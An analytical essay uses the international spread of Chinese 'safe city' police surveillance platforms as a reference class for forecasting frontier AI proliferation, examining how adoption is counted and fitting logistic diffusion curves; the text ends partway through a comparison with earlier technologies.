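# What the Global Spread of Surveillance Technology Implies for Forecasts of Frontier AI Proliferation

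## What are surveillance systems and frontier AI, and what does it mean for them to spread?

Surveillance technology is equipment and software for watching people and tracking where they go. Since 2008, many governments have bought systems in which software recognises faces and number plates in street-camera footage and shows police the results alongside their existing records. Greitens (2020), in *Dealing with demand for China's global surveillance exports*, counted at least 80 countries that had adopted Chinese versions of these systems by 2019. Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at any given time, such as those behind Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. Nearly all of them come from companies in the United States and China, and forecasters want to know how soon everyone else will have the same capabilities. Frontier AI is too new to have much history of its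 own, so it is useful to compare it with surveillance technology, which has been spreading for more than a decade. The comparison only works if "spread" means the same thing in both cases.

### The layers of a safe city system

Huawei, the largest supplier, sells its police surveillance platform as "safe city", a name now used for the whole product type. A safe city system has roughly five layers.

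Cameras are the part of a surveillance system that the public sees. *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (Feldstein, 2019) quotes a company account saying that Huawei installed 1,800 high-definition cameras and 200 traffic surveillance systems in Nairobi. Cameras by themselves only record, so somebody has to watch the screens or review the footage later, and few police forces have the staff to watch two thousand screens.

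A network carries the video from the street to servers, which store it so that officers can search it later. Lechner Központ's *Huawei*, an entry on a Hungarian smart-city website, lists a network, a "video cloud" and a video search tool among the product's subsystems. Storage can be as small as a box that records a few cameras or as large as a data centre, and Dahua, another Chinese manufacturer, offers both.

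Recognition software is the layer that makes the system an AI technology. A face recognition program measures the distinctive features of a face in live or stored footage and compares them with images in a database. If two sets of measurements are close enough, it reports a match. Number-plate software does the same for cars, which is an easier task. Face recognition works very well on sharp images but much worse in bad weather or on blurry photographs.

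Matching requires records to compare against, so the databases form their own layer. They hold criminal records, identity photographs, vehicle registrations and any other data the government has collected and can connect. This layer depends more on the buyer than on the seller, so a country with poor records gets a poor system even if its cameras are good.

The command centre, at the top of the system, is one or more rooms where an analytics platform combines all this for the officers who send out patrols. Nairobi's centre supports more than 9,000 officers and 195 police stations. Its everyday uses are fairly mundane. Engineering News' *Safe city systems to support smart city development in Africa* describes police there gathering video evidence, following number plates, viewing live pictures from cameras near a crime scene and watching traffic jams.

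Cities may buy the five layers at different times and from different companies. Hikvision, the camera maker, describes its own projects in phases, with cameras installed first and "intelligent upgrades" later. One firm may supply the core platform while others supply the extensions, and Greitens notes reports of cities that mix Chinese and Western technology in the same system. Greitens records an adoption only where there is a platform that integrates data, so a city that has only bought Hikvision cameras does not qualify. A count that included cities with only cameras would be larger and would date adoption earlier.

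### What counts as a frontier model

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that runs them. Developers produce the weights, which are stored as a file, by feeding the model large amounts of text, images and other data while an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model gets something wrong. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that this main stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A second stage then refines the model for particular kinds of work.

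"Frontier" AI has no settled definition. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early policy paper, reserves the term for highly capable models that could be dangerous enough to threaten public safety. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) defines frontier models as those that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence, whether or not they are dangerous. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also defines the term by capability, but it includes the leading models in specialised fields and sets no threshold for size or computing power. A relative definition is the most convenient for questions about spread. Under it, a frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability that exists at a given date.

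If the frontier is defined relative to the leaders, frontier AI can't spread to everybody, because a model that everybody has will usually no longer be at the frontier. It therefore makes more sense to forecast the spread of a fixed capability, such as the ability to break into a weakly defended company network without human help. Forecasters can record when a leading model first manages this and then track when others do.

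There are three ways to have such a model. The most common is to use a paid or free service. The user sends a request over the internet, and the developer's computers run the model and return an answer. The weights stay with the developer, who can watch for misuse and close accounts.

Some developers instead publish the weights, producing an open-weight model that anyone can download, run and modify. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) distinguishes this from "open source", which requires a licence granting the freedom to use, study, modify and share the model, and on some views the release of training code and data as well. The strongest open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months, with an average gap of four months in the first part of 2026 according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Downloading one costs next to nothing, but running it can be expensive. Kimi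 K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (for present purposes, weights). Even at half a byte each, they fill 1.4 terabytes, several times the memory of any single AI chip, so the user needs a cluster. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, estimate that it would cost a government tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars to build the facilities to run open or licensed models for its own sensitive work.

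The remaining way to get a frontier model is to train one. A cluster of 100,000 chips, which Woodward and Rogoyski treat as the working unit of frontier training in 2026, costs three to five billion dollars, not including power or researchers. Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is a partial shortcut. As Bengio and colleagues point out, it requires a stronger model that already exists, so it can help others catch up but cannot advance the frontier.

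Many governments fall between the last two cases. They take an open-weight model and spend a few million dollars training it a little further on their own language or laws. Counting these countries as producers would be a mistake in a forecast, even if the result is called a national model, because they could not have made the original and cannot make its successor.

### Use, possession and production

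The word "proliferation" is associated with nuclear weapons, where the main concern is a state getting the bomb. Applied to AI, the word conflates three events. An actor *uses* a capability when it gets the results, regardless of who owns the machinery. It *possesses* the capability when it holds a working copy that the supplier cannot simply switch off. It *produces* the capability when it can make a new one.

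In 2019, many countries were almost certainly using face recognition that nobody there had made. Feldstein found at least 64 countries using it that year, while the best-known tests of the software, run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology between 2014 and 2018, covered algorithms from 39 developers. The comparison is rough because several developers can share a country and some never enter the tests.

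The date of adoption also depends on what counts as adoption. In November 2018 the Philippines signed an agreement with Huawei and a Chinese construction company for a system of 12,000 cameras. Greitens reports that construction was planned to start in early 2020 and the system was to be fully working by 2022. Adoption therefore dates to 2018 if signing the agreement is enough, but to 2022 at the earliest if the system has to be working. The agreement did not include making the technology in the Philippines.

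A government can own surveillance equipment without being able to operate it, and a map of adopting countries does not show which ones rely on the supplier's help. A *Wall Street Journal* investigation, which Feldstein cites, found Huawei technicians in Uganda and Zambia helping officials spy on political opponents. In Malta, by contrast, the director of a safe city project promised that Huawei would not operate the equipment or even have direct access for technical support.

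The gap between use and production is even wider for AI. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 17.8% of the world's working-age population used a generative AI product in the first quarter of 2026. This figure includes any such product, however weak, so it overstates the use of frontier models. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found that only seven countries had a model among the top 200, and Woodward and Rogoyski report that the top fifty all come from two. The number of producer countries therefore depends on how close to the frontier a model must be to count.

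Kimi K3 shows the order in which production, use and possession can occur. Moonshot had produced the model by its release on 16 July 2026, and promised the full weights by 27 July. British and American government evaluators published their tests of its hacking ability on 23 July. Outsiders could therefore use the model a matter of days before they possessed it, while no date was set for anyone else to produce such a model.

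Use can also fall quickly. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to turn the models off for every customer to be sure of complying, and describes this as recalling a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported that Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July. Use therefore dropped sharply and then recovered, while possession did not change, because customers had never held the weights. If Anthropic had published the weights, the order could not have removed the copies.

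An actor may possess a model's weights long before it can use them effectively. Commey (2026) models this delay in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, counting time from the day a developer publishes the weights. Let *ℓ* be the time a particular actor needs to put the weights to effective use, and let *T* be the time at which the same actor would get an adequate substitute some other way, by theft, distillation or a rival's release. The actor gains the capability at min(*T*, *ℓ*), whichever comes sooner. An intelligence agency with a cluster ready might have an *ℓ* close to zero, but for a small ministry with no chips or engineers it could be years, and publication would do little for it in the meantime. Commey assumes values for these delays and does not measure them, but any count of who "has" a model should still separate access to the weights from the ability to use them.

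A country's access to chips largely determines which of the three events is possible there. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) sorts countries into a "Compute North" with chips suitable for training, a "Compute South" with chips suitable only for running models, and a "Compute Desert" with neither. A country in the "Compute Desert" can still use frontier AI through someone else's service, as long as the provider and its government allow it.

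### Surveillance as a reference class

Reference-class forecasting starts with what happened in similar past cases, then considers the details of the current one. Suppose a city expects its new metro line to cost $2 billion. A forecaster would first look up the final costs of earlier metro lines, which form the reference class. If those lines typically ran 30% over budget, the starting estimate would be $2.6 billion, and the planners would have to give reasons for changing it. This method helps forecasters avoid treating every project as unique, but its accuracy depends on which past cases they choose.

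Surveillance technology is arguably a good reference class for frontier AI because it has four useful features that few technologies combine. Its recognition software is itself a form of AI. Its buyers are mostly states, and much of the worry about frontier models is about states having access to them. It is also dual-use, meaning that the same system can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. Serbian critics of Belgrade's system feared that the government would use it against dissenters, while Huawei, in a case study it later removed, credited similar technology with helping to catch a Serbian hit-and-run suspect who had fled to China. Finally, country-level data on adoption go back to 2008.

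Data from eighty adopting countries can show a good deal about how countries differ, including which governments buy early, but much less about how fast the next technology will spread, because all eighty observations are of a single technology.

The main doubt about the comparison is that a surveillance system is mostly installed equipment, which somebody has to ship, mount, wire and repair, while a frontier model is mostly software, which anyone who has the weights can copy at almost no cost. Woodward and Rogoyski look to other precedents, and two of them suggest different forecasts. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, but the controls failed because the knowledge spread through academic papers and open-source software. With GPS, the United States kept the ability to deny others access in a crisis, and Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of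 dollars on their own satellite navigation systems. Encryption looks like the better precedent for models with published weights, and GPS for models sold as a service that a foreign government can shut off.

The spread of surveillance cameras is a poor guide to how fast a model file can spread, but it may be a better guide to what happens after the file arrives. A government that downloads Kimi K3 still has to buy the chips, house and power them, and find people who can keep them running.

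## How is the spread of surveillance technology counted?

Researchers work out which countries have bought AI surveillance systems from documents that someone chose to publish, such as press releases, news stories, contracts and loan records. They can't use customs records, because the standard codes for traded goods include none for artificial intelligence. Their datasets differ in what they count (countries, agreements, state-financed projects or individual sales) and in how much of the technology a buyer must have to be included.

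### Countries

The broadest count of countries is the index that Feldstein compiled for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute in Washington. In 2019 one full-time researcher and some volunteers searched public sources on 176 countries, excluding states with fewer than 250,000 people. They found AI surveillance in 75. A country qualified if its government had a smart city or safe city platform (56 countries), face recognition (64) or "smart policing" software, which uses data for tasks such as predicting crime (52). Many countries had more than one. The researchers gave the most weight to reports in major newspapers and counted blog posts only if several other sources agreed. They excluded at least eight countries, including Hungary, Peru and Sri Lanka, because the evidence was anecdotal. A looser standard of evidence that admitted those eight would have raised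 the total by about a tenth, to 83.

The index records only whether a country has the technology, not how heavily the country uses it. France, where Marseille was building a network of nearly a thousand cameras, is recorded the same way as China. *Critiquing Carnegie's AI Surveillance Paper*, published by the video surveillance trade publication IPVM, objects that this misjudges how much more China uses the technology than Western democracies do. IPVM also found errors in the list of each country's main suppliers, and Feldstein revised parts of the work in response. Feldstein avoided a scale because he considered public information too thin to score countries without introducing the researcher's own bias, which seems right. The index also can't show growth over time, since Feldstein considers it nearly impossible to assign systems to particular years.

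The update, Feldstein's *AI & Big Data Global Surveillance Index (2022 updated)*, raises the total to 97 of 179 countries. It lists public face recognition in 78 countries, smart policing in 69, smart or safe city platforms in 64 and social media surveillance in 38. The rise from 75 in 2019 to 97 is not a count of new buyers, because the update makes social media surveillance a separate category and covers "big data" as well as AI, and three more years of reporting may have exposed systems that already existed in 2019. The update also leaves out automated passport gates at airports and anything on private premises. Its description uses both "have acquired" and "actively using" for governments with these capabilities, so it is unclear whether the total measures possession or use.

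Greitens used a stricter criterion, counting only countries with a full Chinese police platform, and found at least 80. Greitens also gives the year of each adoption, which makes this the more useful dataset for estimating speed. However, the published curve is cumulative and counts each country once, from its first platform, so it doesn't show when a country expands to more cities or abandons a system. The last point on the curve is probably too low, because some 2019 adoptions had not yet been reported when Greitens published in April 2020.

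### Agreements, financed projects and sales

A count of agreements can show surveillance technology spreading to more cities within a country, which a count of countries would miss. *Watching Huawei's "Safe Cities"* (2019), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, lists 73 agreements in 52 countries. CSIS included contracts, memoranda of understanding (which are often non-binding) and other kinds of collaboration, including deals between Huawei and private companies. An agreement qualified if it mentioned a "safe city" or included even one of the security products that Huawei sells under that label, such as street cameras. Each agreement counts once, even though one might cover a whole country and another a single shopping development.

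AidData, a research group at William & Mary, a university in Virginia, counts projects that the Chinese state supports with money or goods. *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* (Carter and Carter, 2025) uses its records to identify 153 Huawei projects in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017, worth about $1.6 billion. This count includes projects other than surveillance systems. Communications projects make up 90% of the value, and that category mixes surveillance equipment with ordinary telephone networks. The largest item that Carter and Carter describe is a $300 million credit to Indonesia's state-owned telephone company. Education projects, often training courses, are the second most common type but account for almost none of the money.

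According to AidData's *Tracking Underreported Financial Flows*, researchers search loan agreements in government gazettes, the debt records of borrowing countries and the annual reports of Chinese state banks before they turn to the press. This should catch projects that no company advertised, but it will miss ordinary commercial sales with no Chinese state support. The data also include pledges as well as firm commitments, as beSpacific's *AidData’s Global Chinese Development Finance Dataset, Version 2.0* notes. The Huawei series stops in 2017, while Greitens dates most adoptions to the last few years before 2020. AidData's *China's Global Loans and Grants Dataset, Version 1.0* (2025) extends the underlying records to 2023, so researchers could now extend the Huawei count beyond 2017.

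The largest dataset counts individual sales between any two countries. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) built it for *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, starting from the bibliography of Feldstein's 2019 index, which has 1,300 citations covering 75 importing countries. A program downloaded each source, and language software extracted the exporting country, the importing country, the company, the year and whether the deal concerned a smart city. At least one research assistant then checked every entry. Only 313 of the 1,300 citations described a trade deal.

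To find deals that Feldstein had not looked for, Beraja and colleagues then searched the website of every company in the index and news about those companies. They put these 15,351 further sources through the same procedure, which raised the total to 1,377 deals and the number of importing countries to 132. Because a list of companies drawn from a report on surveillance states might be biased, they also searched for deals by the 2,878 surveillance AI firms in Capital IQ, a financial database. The final set has 1,636 deals, from 36 exporting countries to 136 importing countries. For most of their analysis they kept only the 100 largest economies, which leaves 1,488 deals.

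The last step added 259 deals but only four importing countries. The list of importing countries therefore looks nearly complete, at least for sales that companies announce, but more searching would probably add more deals.

Beraja and colleagues checked how much their procedure missed by reading all 206 sources on Google that the software had rejected. They found two real deals among them, an error rate of about 1%. This is reassuring about the software, but the check doesn't measure how many deals were never announced, because it covered only documents the search had already found, and Google is a company with unusually wide coverage.

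This dataset includes sales of much less than a police platform, such as a safe city service in Laos, security equipment that the German company Bosch supplied for the bridge between Hong Kong, Zhuhai and Macao, and "digital intelligence" tools that Brazil's federal police used to trace drug smugglers' assets. It also includes deals between two companies, on the grounds that private firms often buy as subcontractors for a government. The figure of 136 importing countries is therefore a poor estimate of how many governments run AI surveillance, though it is better evidence of how far the suppliers' trade reaches.

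### From 18 countries to more than 100

In 2018 and 2019, several organisations estimated how many countries had Chinese surveillance technology. Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights, gave the lowest figure, 18. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute gave 43. Huawei gave the highest figure in its annual report for 2018, which claimed more than 700 cities in over 100 "countries and regions".

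| Countries | Who counted | What they counted |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | Freedom House, 2018 | AI surveillance technology from Chinese companies, among 65 countries |
| 43 | Australian Strategic Policy Institute, April 2019 | Chinese surveillance technology |
| 52 | CSIS, November 2019 | Huawei safe city agreements, including memoranda |
| 63 | Feldstein, September 2019 | AI surveillance technology linked to any Chinese company |
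| 80 | Greitens, April 2020 | Police data platforms from Chinese companies |
| Over 100 | Huawei, annual report for 2018 | Its own "safe city solutions" |

Much of the gap between the lowest count and the others comes from which countries were examined. Freedom House assessed only 65 countries, so its count could not have exceeded 65. Those countries were also not typical, so scaling up its count of 18 (28%) to 176 countries is unreliable, even though the result, about 49, is close to the figures from CSIS and the Australian institute. Feldstein found Chinese AI surveillance in 63 countries, including 47 of Freedom House's 65 (72%) but only 16 of the other 111 or so (about 14%). The countries that Freedom House follows may be more eager buyers, or they may have more journalists and watchdogs to report a purchase.

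Feldstein presents the change from 18 to 47 countries as a rise over one year, and some of it must be. But Freedom House's assessment ran from June 2017 to May 2018, and most of Feldstein's sources date from 2017 to 2019, so the two periods overlap. Some of the 29 extra countries probably already had the technology when Freedom House missed it. A forecaster who treated the whole difference as growth would conclude, from counts by two teams using different methods, that Chinese surveillance technology more than doubled its reach in a year.

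Greitens found 28 more countries than CSIS despite using a stricter definition, which should have lowered the count. Greitens required a full platform, while CSIS would accept an agreement for cameras. One reason for the higher count is that CSIS looked only at Huawei, while Greitens included other Chinese suppliers. Language is probably another reason. CSIS searched in English and Chinese, while Greitens also searched in French and Spanish, which officials and newspapers use across much of West Africa and Latin America. Both could have missed a purchase that appeared only in the Arabic, Russian or Portuguese press.

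Some counts also draw on others, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they are accurate. Feldstein found Huawei's technology in at least 50 countries, and CSIS found Huawei agreements in 52, but CSIS used Feldstein's index as one of its sources.

Huawei has a commercial reason to count generously, since a mayor may feel safer buying what 700 other cities have bought. It gives the figure without defining "safe city solution", and it declined when Greitens asked for the list of countries in June 2019. Earlier figures are also doubtful. Carter and Carter report 40 countries with Huawei's smart city surveillance technology in 2017 and at least 90 in 2018. Installing a police platform usually takes longer than a year, so a change in what people were counting is a more likely explanation for the increase than adoption by fifty more countries.

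Greitens concludes that the true number lies between the Western counts and Huawei's. Eighty is the best supported starting point, because each case had to meet a stated threshold, but it is a minimum. The true number could exceed Huawei's figure of a hundred, which leaves out countries that bought only from Huawei's Chinese competitors, but the number of countries with full platforms in 2019 is unlikely to have been much higher.

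### Errors that affect every count

All of these datasets rely largely on announcements, and an announced system may never run. *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance* (Feldstein, 2022) describes a smart city project in Kenya that had barely started after thirteen years. Even when a project goes ahead, its adoption date can be as uncertain as the Philippine system's. The Ugandan government was promised cameras for Kampala, the capital, in 2014 and formally received the system in 2015, but in September 2016 it was still waiting for Huawei to finish it. A two-year error has little effect on a list of countries but is significant in a time series that covers only twelve years.

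Secret contracts make the totals too low. Carter and Carter report that Chinese companies often insist on confidentiality. Ecuador's contracts with China became public only after the Panama Papers leak of 2016, and in Mauritius the police and the telephone company had to cite confidentiality when civil society groups asked about their safe city project. Eduardo Ferreyra, an Argentine campaigner whom Feldstein quotes, has found that governments, too, avoid publishing contract details for new surveillance technology.

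Secrecy also distorts comparisons between countries, because a country with a hidden contract is counted among those without Chinese technology. If the technology has an effect, that group will show some of it, and the difference between the groups will look smaller than it is. Carter and Carter therefore treat their estimates as a lower bound. American companies may also keep quiet about sales to autocracies to avoid criticism, which would make China look like a more distinctive supplier than it is. Beraja and colleagues reran their comparisons without the United States and got very similar results, and they cite an American press release about a sale to Kuwait as evidence that American companies do advertise such sales. Both points address only American companies, and European or Israeli firms may have the same reasons to keep quiet.

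Counts can include unbuilt projects and miss hidden contracts, so the total could be too high or too low. Nobody has measured the size of either error, and both probably vary by country. A free press makes the public more likely to learn of a contract, and also to learn if the project stalls.

Prices are the weakest part of the record. Beraja and colleagues have them for roughly 80 of their 1,636 deals, about 5%. The median is $22.5 million for Chinese sales and $21.5 million for all others. In AidData's records, the median Huawei transfer is $1.2 million, about a nineteenth of the Chinese median above. Some of the difference arises because AidData includes training courses and small donations. Companies may also be more willing to publish the price of a large contract. Multiplying 1,636 deals by $22 million would give a nearly meaningless estimate of about $36 billion for the world market.

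### Camera totals

Estimates of the number of surveillance cameras in the world are mostly less reliable than the country counts, though they look more exact. The best known come from IHS Markit, a market research company whose technology branch later became part of Informa Tech. According to its *Video Surveillance Installed Base Report* (2019), the company bases its estimates on the number of cameras manufacturers ship each year, which it has tracked since 2004, rather than on a count of installed cameras.

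Any total calculated from shipments depends on how long cameras last. If manufacturers ship 150 million cameras every year and each lasts five years, 750 million are in place at any time. If each lasts seven years, the total is 1,050 million, which is 40% higher.

IHS's first world total was 245 million cameras, according to IPVM's *IHS Reports 245 Million Security Cameras Are Installed Worldwide*. Security Today's *Study* (2019) reports that by late 2019 IHS estimated 770 million, 54% of them in China, and forecast more than one billion by 2021. Biometric Update's *Global sales of video surveillance equipment projected to surpass $20 billion* adds that the figure covers "professionally installed" cameras, which would include many in shops and offices that police never see.

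The forecast of one billion cameras is now repeated as an established figure. *The world's most surveilled cities*, a ranking that the technology review website Comparitech updated in 2025, still gives a worldwide total of about one billion, citing IHS. Omdia, Informa's research arm, published a newer estimate in 2022, but only for subscribers, which may be why the older number keeps circulating. ABI Research's *New Advancements in AI and Edge Computing Energize Commercial Video Surveillance Market* (2023) forecasts 1.2 billion cameras in 2030, based on ABI's earlier data and interviews with manufacturers and service providers. IHS and ABI were probably counting different things, because otherwise the world would add only about 200 million cameras in nine years.

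Comparitech also estimates that China has 700 million cameras, and this figure is harder to defend. *Both China and U.S. see rise in video surveillance cameras* gives IHS's own forecast for China in 2021 as 567 million. TechNode's *China to have 626 million surveillance cameras within 3 years* (2017) gives an earlier, higher forecast of 626 million by about 2020. Comparitech says all 700 million cameras belong to Skynet, the Chinese police network, but a 2022 Voice of America report, summarised by Chinascope, gives Skynet a little over 200 million. Comparitech says it uses the lower figure when two conflict, but it does not seem to have done so here.

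Comparitech calculates its camera figures for Chinese cities from a national average instead of counting cameras in each city. It divides 700 million cameras by the national population, gets 494.25 cameras per 1,000 people, and applies that ratio to every city. Shanghai's figure of 15,065,778 cameras was produced this way. Because every Chinese city is assigned the same ratio, they all appear at the top of the ranking.

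Outside China, a city's rank can depend on whose cameras are counted. Comparitech gives Lahore 410,297 cameras, or 27.67 per 1,000 people, which puts it among the leading cities in the world. About 400,000 are private cameras that the police have mapped so they know where to ask for footage. Without these, Lahore has around 10,000, or 0.7 per 1,000. PetaPixel's *These Cities Have the Most Surveillance Cameras in The World* (2025) reports on a NeoMam Studios study that excluded private cameras unless the government had access to them, and ranked Washington, D.C. first. Including planned cameras can also inflate totals, as including planned platforms does elsewhere. Delhi fell out of Comparitech's top ten partly because its earlier total included cameras that were never installed.

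Shipments are also becoming a less reliable measure of how many cameras are in use. Security World Market's *Surveillance industry faces unprecedented price increases* reports that China's market shrank in 2025 for the fourth year running, and that upgrades and replacements are displacing new projects. A replacement camera counts as a shipment but doesn't increase the number in use. The Decoder's *China turns its aging camera network into an AI-powered mass surveillance apparatus* reports that local authorities are connecting millions of old cameras to vision and language models so that police can search video by typing a description. This doesn't change the total number of cameras, even though the connected ones can do far more than when IHS first counted them.

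## How fast did surveillance systems spread between countries?

Greitens's dataset is the best one for measuring speed because it gives the running total of countries with a Chinese police platform for each year from 2008 to 2019. Most of the 80 or more adoptions came in the last several years of that period. The total rose slowly and then steeply, which looks like the lower part of an S-shaped curve. Economists have used such curves to describe the spread of new technologies since 1957, when Zvi Griliches fitted them to the adoption of hybrid corn seed in the American Midwest.

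### The logistic curve

The standard S-shaped curve is the logistic curve:

N(t) = K / (1 + A·e^(−rt))

N(t) is the number of countries that have adopted by time t, measured in years since 2008. K is the ceiling, the number of countries that will ever adopt. A sets the starting level, because the formula reduces to K/(1 + A) at t = 0, so a small start means a large A. The constant e is about 2.718.

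While few countries have adopted, the number of adopters grows at a rate of about r a year, so it doubles roughly every 1.7 years if r is 0.40. This percentage growth slows as fewer countries are left to adopt. The number of countries joining per year is r·N·(1 − N/K), where N is the number that have already adopted and K is the number that eventually will. It peaks when half the eventual adopters have joined and falls towards zero as N approaches K.

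Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a working paper for the World Intellectual Property Organization, describe two kinds of explanation for the shape of the adoption curve. One treats adoption like an epidemic, in which each new user makes the technology less risky for the next. The other says that buyers differ in size, skills and money, so some are ready years before others. Both are plausible for police platforms, since a mayor may copy a neighbouring city and a rich government may be able to pay sooner. A good fit to the curve would not show which explanation is right.

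Two totals and an assumed ceiling are enough to draw the curve. For illustration, this example assumes that 2 countries had platforms in 2008 and uses Greitens's count of 80 for 2019. With a ceiling of 150, A must be 74, because 150/(1 + 74) = 2. To reach 80 eleven years later, 74·e^(−11r) must equal 150/80 − 1, or 0.875. Solving for r gives ln(74/0.875)/11, or 0.40 a year. The curve then takes ln(81)/r, or about 11 years, to go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling.

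| Assumed ceiling | r per year | Years from 10% to 90% of ceiling | Year it reaches half the ceiling | Countries in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.48 | 9.2 | 2016 | 99 |
| 150 | 0.40 | 10.9 | 2019 | 143 |
| 195 (almost every country) | 0.38 | 11.5 | 2020 | 177 |

Nearly doubling the ceiling lowers the growth rate, r, by only a fifth, so the data determine the pace of spread fairly well. They barely constrain the ceiling, however. All three curves pass through 80 countries in 2019, but by 2026 the highest is 78 countries above the lowest. S-curves generally have this problem because their early parts look much the same wherever they level off.

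The estimate of r depends more on the assumed number of countries with a platform in 2008 than on the ceiling. Across the same three ceilings, r is between 0.45 and 0.54 if 1 country had a platform that year, and between 0.30 and 0.39 if 5 did. The climb from 10% to 90% could therefore take 8 to 15 years. An undercount in 2019 makes less difference. If the true total that year was 90, r would be 0.43 instead of 0.40 with a ceiling of 150. These estimates suggest that r was about 0.4 and probably between 0.3 and 0.5.

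These curves pass through both totals by construction, so the match is not evidence that the logistic shape is right. Greitens's remark that most adoptions came in "the last several years" provides a rough check. The three curves reach 40 countries, half of the 2019 total, in 2015 or 2016, while a straight line from 2 to 80 would have reached 40 in 2013. The logistic curve therefore fits this remark better than steady growth does, but the remark is too vague to distinguish it from other curves that bend upwards.

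### Later evidence from Africa

The best test of the curve after 2019 comes from Africa. *The Rise of Chinese Surveillance Technology in Africa*, published by the American privacy group EPIC, dates the continent's first Chinese safe city system to 2014. The China-Global South Project's *Huawei's Surveillance Technology Program "Safe Cities" Now Active in 12 African Countries* took its figure from the CSIS study of November 2019. *Chinese Companies Expand Surveillance Projects in Africa* (Shinn, 2026) summarises the most recent count, from a China-Africa Security Radar article of 21 March 2026, which found that at least 26 African countries have Chinese safe city systems that are operating, planned or stalled. The newest is Guinea, whose system will cover 324 sites in eight cities.

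A forecaster in late 2019 could have fitted a logistic curve to the counts of 1 African country in 2014 and 12 in 2019, with all 54 countries on the continent as the ceiling. That curve grows at a rate (r) of 0.54 per year and reaches about 48 countries by March 2026. The actual count was 26, even including planned and stalled projects, so growth slowed long before the count approached 54.

CSIS's *China's Smart Cities in Africa* suggests some reasons for the slowdown. China has scaled back its digital programme abroad because of its own debts, and African enthusiasm for smart city projects has waned as costs and practical problems have mounted. Either the African ceiling is close to half the continent, or the growth rate r fell after 2019. We can't tell which from the logistic curve, because it assumes that both stay constant.

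The African figures also count against the lowest world ceiling, 100, though less clearly. With that ceiling, the curve adds only 19 countries worldwide between 2019 and 2026, while the African count alone rose by 14. Part of this rise is an artefact, because CSIS looked only at Huawei and found 52 countries worldwide, while Greitens found 80. If CSIS missed African buyers at the same rate as buyers elsewhere, about 18 African countries had agreements in 2019 and the real increase was about 8. That would be a large share of 19 for one continent, but it is possible, since Africa started late and had more catching up to do. A world ceiling somewhat above 100 fits this evidence better than one near 195.

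Counts of African adopters depend heavily on the definition. CSIS names nine countries currently using Chinese-backed smart city systems, while Jili's *Digital Sovereignty in Postcolonial Africa* counts 16 governments that use Huawei surveillance technology in their everyday operations. Nine is almost certainly too low. The Institute of Development Studies (IDS), a British research centre, examined 11 African countries that have deployed Chinese cameras in public spaces, and seven of them, including Nigeria, Egypt and Algeria, are missing from the CSIS list. The two lists together contain 16 countries, so the number with a surveillance system running in 2026 probably lies between 16 and 26. A forecaster who compared CSIS's nine with the 12 from 2019 would wrongly conclude that surveillance systems were disappearing from Africa.

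### Growth within adopting countries

Greitens's curve tracks each country's first adoption, so it misses most of the trade, which comes later. In Beraja and colleagues' data, the average country has 13.2 import deals, so at most one deal in thirteen can be a country's first. The standard deviation, 23.6, is larger than the average, which means that a few countries buy far more than the rest. The average country has only 1.9 deals with Chinese sellers, so first adoption leaves out a smaller share of the Chinese trade, though still about half or more.

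The deals also became more frequent. The data run from 2008 to 2021, and more than half of the deals in the main sample date from 2018 or later, so the last four years averaged at least two and a half times as many deals a year as the first ten. Some of this increase may not be real, because a company's website is more likely to show a recent sale than one from 2009. Huawei's own claims also show growth. Greitens notes that the company's 2018 figure was triple the one in its 2015 report, a continuous growth rate of about 0.37 a year.

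Growth can be just as fast inside a single country. ChinaFile, an online magazine about China, compiled official notices of surveillance purchases by Chinese authorities and found that their number grew nearly twentyfold between 2010 and 2019, a growth rate of about 0.33 a year. The similarity to the r for countries is probably a coincidence, because the notices measure new purchases in each year and Greitens's curve measures a running total. In 2019, authorities in at least 998 counties, a third of China's total, bought surveillance equipment.

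A country may count as having adopted surveillance technology after a very small first purchase. Cameroon began in 2014 with 70 Huawei cameras across six localities, according to the China-Global South Project. Some sources say the government hopes to have 24,000 nationwide, more than 340 times as many.

Elsewhere in Africa the systems are larger but still modest. ADF Magazine's *Invasive Surveillance Tech Violates Africans' Freedoms* (2026), reporting on the IDS research, gives Nigeria 10,000 smart cameras, Egypt 6,000, and Algeria and Uganda about 5,000 each. ADF Magazine reports elsewhere that a typical purchase is between 2,000 and 5,000 cameras. It puts the total cost to the 11 countries at nearly $2 billion, while Semafor's *Africa's rising spending on Chinese surveillance tech* (2026) puts it at more than $2 billion. Nigeria accounts for over $470 million. A map showing only which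 countries had adopted these systems would not distinguish Nigeria today from Cameroon in 2014.

### Comparison with earlier technologies

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) estimates how long 166 countries took to adopt 15 technologies, from the steamship to the internet. It defines the adoption lag as the time between a technology's invention and its adoption in a given country. Old records seldom show a country's first purchase, so the paper infers the adoption date from the curvature of later figures, such as tonnes of shipping or numbers of telephones. This works because use rises steeply soon after adoption and then flattens. Argentina's merchant fleet, for example, grew more steeply than the American one over the same years, which implies that Argentina adopted steam and motor ships later.

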